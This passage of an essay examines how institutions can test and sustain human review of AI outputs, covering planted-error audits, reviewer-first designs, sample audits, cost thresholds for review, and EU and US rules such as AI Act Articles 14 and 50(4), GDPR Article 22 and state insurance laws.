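To plant errors without putting anyone at risk, a hospital can take an old scan whose outcome it knows, remove the patient's details, attach a wrong AI result and put the scan in the worklist under an invented name. It should never alter the AI's output for a current patient, even if it plans to correct it an hour later, because a colleague might act on the error first. The software should block any letter, prescription or bill for the invented name, and tell the reviewer as soon as she signs whether she caught the error. Managers also need to count the test cases as part of the day's work, or real patients will get less time.

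A newsroom can run a similar test with old stories. An editor gives a colleague the original notes and an AI draft with one planted fault, such as an invented quotation or a missing line about a suspect's release. The draft goes into a queue that cannot publish to the website. The names should be fictitious, because a draft that falsely accuses a real person could do harm if it leaked. For a chatbot that answers readers, staff can ask the test questions themselves, so no reader sees the answers.

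Airport security has used planted errors for decades. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and the screener learns immediately whether a suspicious object was real or added by the software. This practice scores screeners' performance, and also gives them feedback and more frequent targets.

Planting errors more often also makes the score harder to interpret. If the AI is wrong in one case in 1,000 and the hospital plants an error in one case in 50, reviewers see errors about 21 times as often as they would without the planted ones. They will probably search harder, so the score will overstate how well they would do without the programme. But if the programme continues, they will also give real cases the extra attention.

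The planted errors must also resemble the ones the AI makes. A reviewer who catches every obvious error, such as a report that puts the heart on the wrong side, may still miss a faint nodule. A hospital could copy errors from its incident records, though these contain only the ones somebody noticed.

*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares results under a neutral instruction and an explicit instruction to audit. With people, this comparison could help explain a low score. A radiologist who finds 90 per cent of planted errors when asked to look for them, but 30 per cent in her normal work, has the skill and probably lacks time or attention. One who finds 30 per cent both times needs training, or can't see the evidence. *Known Good, Known Bad* cautions that the protocol would need to be validated on clinical cases with clinical judges before being used in patient care.

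### What the evidence says about remedies

The most popular remedy is to have reviewers commit to an opinion before they see the AI's answer, but the results are mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own assessment first scored no better than those who saw the AI's first. The results were more favourable in German breast screening, where one in 11 of the alerts shown after a radiologist had cleared a scan led to a cancer diagnosis. But those alerts prompted radiologists to recheck their own decisions, so the result doesn't measure how well they catch the AI's errors.

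In a 2022 experiment called *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists used AI advice differently if they recorded a provisional answer before seeing it. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore protects reviewers from bad advice partly by making them more attached to their own opinions, which helps only if they are usually right when they disagree with the AI.

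Reading every scan from scratch also takes longer. If each one takes a minute more than checking the AI's draft, a reviewer who reads 100 scans a day needs an extra 100 minutes. A quicker version hides the AI's answer in a random tenth of cases until the reviewer has recorded her own, which adds only ten minutes. This won't protect the other nine-tenths, but it shows how well she does without the AI and how often she abandons a right answer after seeing a wrong one.

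Prompts that force reflection reduce over-reliance, at least in the laboratory. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions with a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, wait for the AI's answer or click to request it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the answer with an explanation, but still followed it sometimes, and participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. The participants weren't professionals working through a long list. A busy doctor may learn to click through a prompt, and even a 20-second pause on each of 100 drafts adds 33 minutes.

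Showing people how uncertain the AI is made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. An institution can make better use of the same information by using it to decide which cases a person sees.

Sending only selected cases to people is the approach best supported by evidence from real work, chiefly the MASAI trial, in which radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and found more cancers. But two systems that are about equally accurate can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. Their accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one agent's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Over 10,000 tasks, that is 960 extra reviews. A hospital that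 compares two products on accuracy alone could easily buy the one that needs far more checking.

Auditing a random sample of reviewed cases reveals errors that the reviewers missed. An auditor who rechecked 300 of the 1,000 cases would expect to find about ten errors left by reviewer B and at most one left by reviewer A. At three minutes a case, this would take 15 hours. If the auditor found no errors, the true rate of remaining errors would probably be below 1 per cent. The auditor should not see the AI's answer or the reviewer's, because they may lead the auditor to repeat the same mistakes.

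*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI systems that do research and engineering, proposes a useful record for such audits. For each output, a company would note what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped the reviewer, what defects it contained, how serious they were and when somebody found them. The timing is especially informative because if reviewers used to find most defects and customers now find them, review has got worse even if the total number of defects hasn't changed.

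We lack good evidence that any of these remedies has a lasting effect on professionals who review AI output every day. Given the costs, I would start with sample audits and planted errors, because they show whether an institution needs the other remedies.

### When to oversee the rules instead of the cases

Checking every case is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to justify the work. Let *k* be the cost of checking one case and *e* the AI's error rate, with *c* as before. Leaving aside any correct outputs she spoils, review pays for itself when the average harm from an error is greater than

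*k*/(*e*·*c*).

If a check costs $10 (about the price of a radiologist's reading in the chest X-ray study), the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors, checking is worth the money when an error would do more than about $560 of harm. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 40 per cent of errors, that threshold rises to $25,000. A missed cancer plainly does more harm than that, but an unsuitable acne cream usually doesn't, which is a reasonable argument for Utah's plan to move from approving every prescription to checking a sample.

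Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches many outputs and changes the system or how people use it. In their radiology example, a governance committee limits the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the vendor. These decisions about the rules for using the AI can prevent more harm than a radiologist who corrects the same fault one report at a time.

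Rule-level oversight can reasonably replace case-by-case review when a single error does limited or reversible harm, someone will discover errors soon, and the people in charge can quickly change or stop the system. A camera-guided sprayer meets all three conditions fairly well, and rule-level oversight is the only kind possible for it. A chatbot that answers questions about criminal suspects does not meet them all, because a false accusation does serious harm and may go unnoticed if its only reader believes it.

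How quickly an error is found matters because software can repeat it in every similar case. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases a day and its error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent after an update. An auditor who checks 20 cases a day would expect to find ten errors in ten working days instead of two, which should be enough to reveal the problem. By then, the update would have caused about 400 extra errors. That may be acceptable for reminders to book an eye test, but it would be dangerous for doses of a blood thinner. A hospital could check far more cases just after each update, or test the update on old cases first.

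The people who set the rules need the same six conditions as the people who review cases. A committee that meets twice a year, sees only the vendor's figures and can't switch the product off has no more effective control than a doctor who signs drafts without reading them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions that directly concern human review, but only one applies so far. The table also includes the older data protection law and two American state laws.

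| Rule | In force in December 2026? | What it requires of the human role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No. It applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | A person must be able to oversee the system |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Publishers must label AI text unless someone has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility |
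| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Yes, since 2018 | Software alone may not make certain important decisions, with exceptions |
| California and Arizona insurance laws | Yes | A clinician must make or review certain refusals of coverage |

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, override them and stop them. These requirements mostly concern the product's design, so a provider could meet them with a clear screen and a stop button even if the hospital that bought the system gave its doctors only four seconds a case. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum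 review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation is important because when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

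The dates for Article 14 changed in July, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act. The regulation attributes the implementation problems partly to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures that support their understanding.

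Oversight rules for farm machines may come from a different law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the July law, explains that the law moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves detailed rules to each sector's own laws. Those laws are supposed to eventually add requirements that correspond to the AI Act's, including those on oversight. Article 14 therefore probably won't determine how much control the manufacturer of a camera-guided sprayer must give a European farmer.

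Whether Article 14 tests if human oversight works in practice will depend heavily on the technical standards, because a system that meets an official standard counts as complying with the requirements that standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The bodies could require a practical test of reviewers, such as planted errors, or only a document describing who is supposed to check what.

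### A label for text that nobody checked

Article 50(4) comes closer to testing the substance of oversight. It requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) describes review as a deliberate examination of the content by someone with relevant knowledge, with fact-checking as a minimum requirement. A grammar check, an editorial policy, a check by another AI, or a quick approval without engaging with the text's substance does not count.

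Under the guidelines, the exemption lapses if AI substantially alters an article after the editor has signed it off. In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper's website publishes an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. The newspaper must label the summary unless somebody has reviewed the summary itself, even if an editor has already checked the article. In Europe, this rule would apply to summaries much like the ones McClatchy's tool produces.

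The test has a large gap because Article 50(4) doesn't cover the individual chatbot answers that editors are least able to check. The Commission does not treat a news summary as published if a chatbot shows it only to the user who asked for it. Another part of Article 50 still requires the chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Even where the rule applies, a publisher can run thousands of unchecked AI articles as long as it says that AI wrote them. Politico's contract, by contrast, required human oversight of AI in newsgathering. A publisher that breaks the labelling rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The authorities will still have to find out what an editor did. The Commission lets media companies use their existing editorial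 processes as evidence, which is practical but leaves room for a process that exists mainly on paper. The courts could also interpret the rule differently from the Commission's guidelines.

### When a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. According to the law firm TLT, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or European or national law allows them. The obvious way around the restriction is to have an employee sign off on the automated decisions.

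The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this ruling rested on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice also worried that people would otherwise lose their right to an explanation of how the score worked.

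The judgment's test is based on what determined the outcome rather than who had formal authority. A European insurer whose doctors signed thousands of denials without reading them would have trouble arguing that the doctors had made the decisions. But the phrase "in almost all cases" has the same weakness as an override rate. Reviewer A was an excellent reviewer and accepted 98.2 per cent of the AI's outputs. A court that looked only at how often people follow a machine would treat careful review of an accurate system as a formality. It would also need to know what the reviewers examined and whether they could have caught an error.

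The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. An early draft from the Council, which represents member states, seems to have removed them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to agree its own. The existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply until the Council and Parliament pass a new law.

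### American rules on coverage decisions

Several American states have responded to automated insurance denials by requiring a clinician to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision, considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

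Arizona's wording comes closer to requiring a real review, because a medical director who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has not reviewed them individually. California's list of what the clinician must consider would also be hard to satisfy without opening the file. But neither law sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to measure how many wrong denials their reviewers catch. Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

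State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, as the employers of most Americans with job-based health insurance do. Where the laws do apply, enforcement will probably depend on records. A regulator could soon see whether a doctor had made the decisions by asking an insurer for the time spent on each denial, the files opened and the share of denials reversed on appeal. Few patients are likely to appeal, so the appeal figures could mislead, and the regulator should also have independent doctors recheck a random sample of unchallenged denials.
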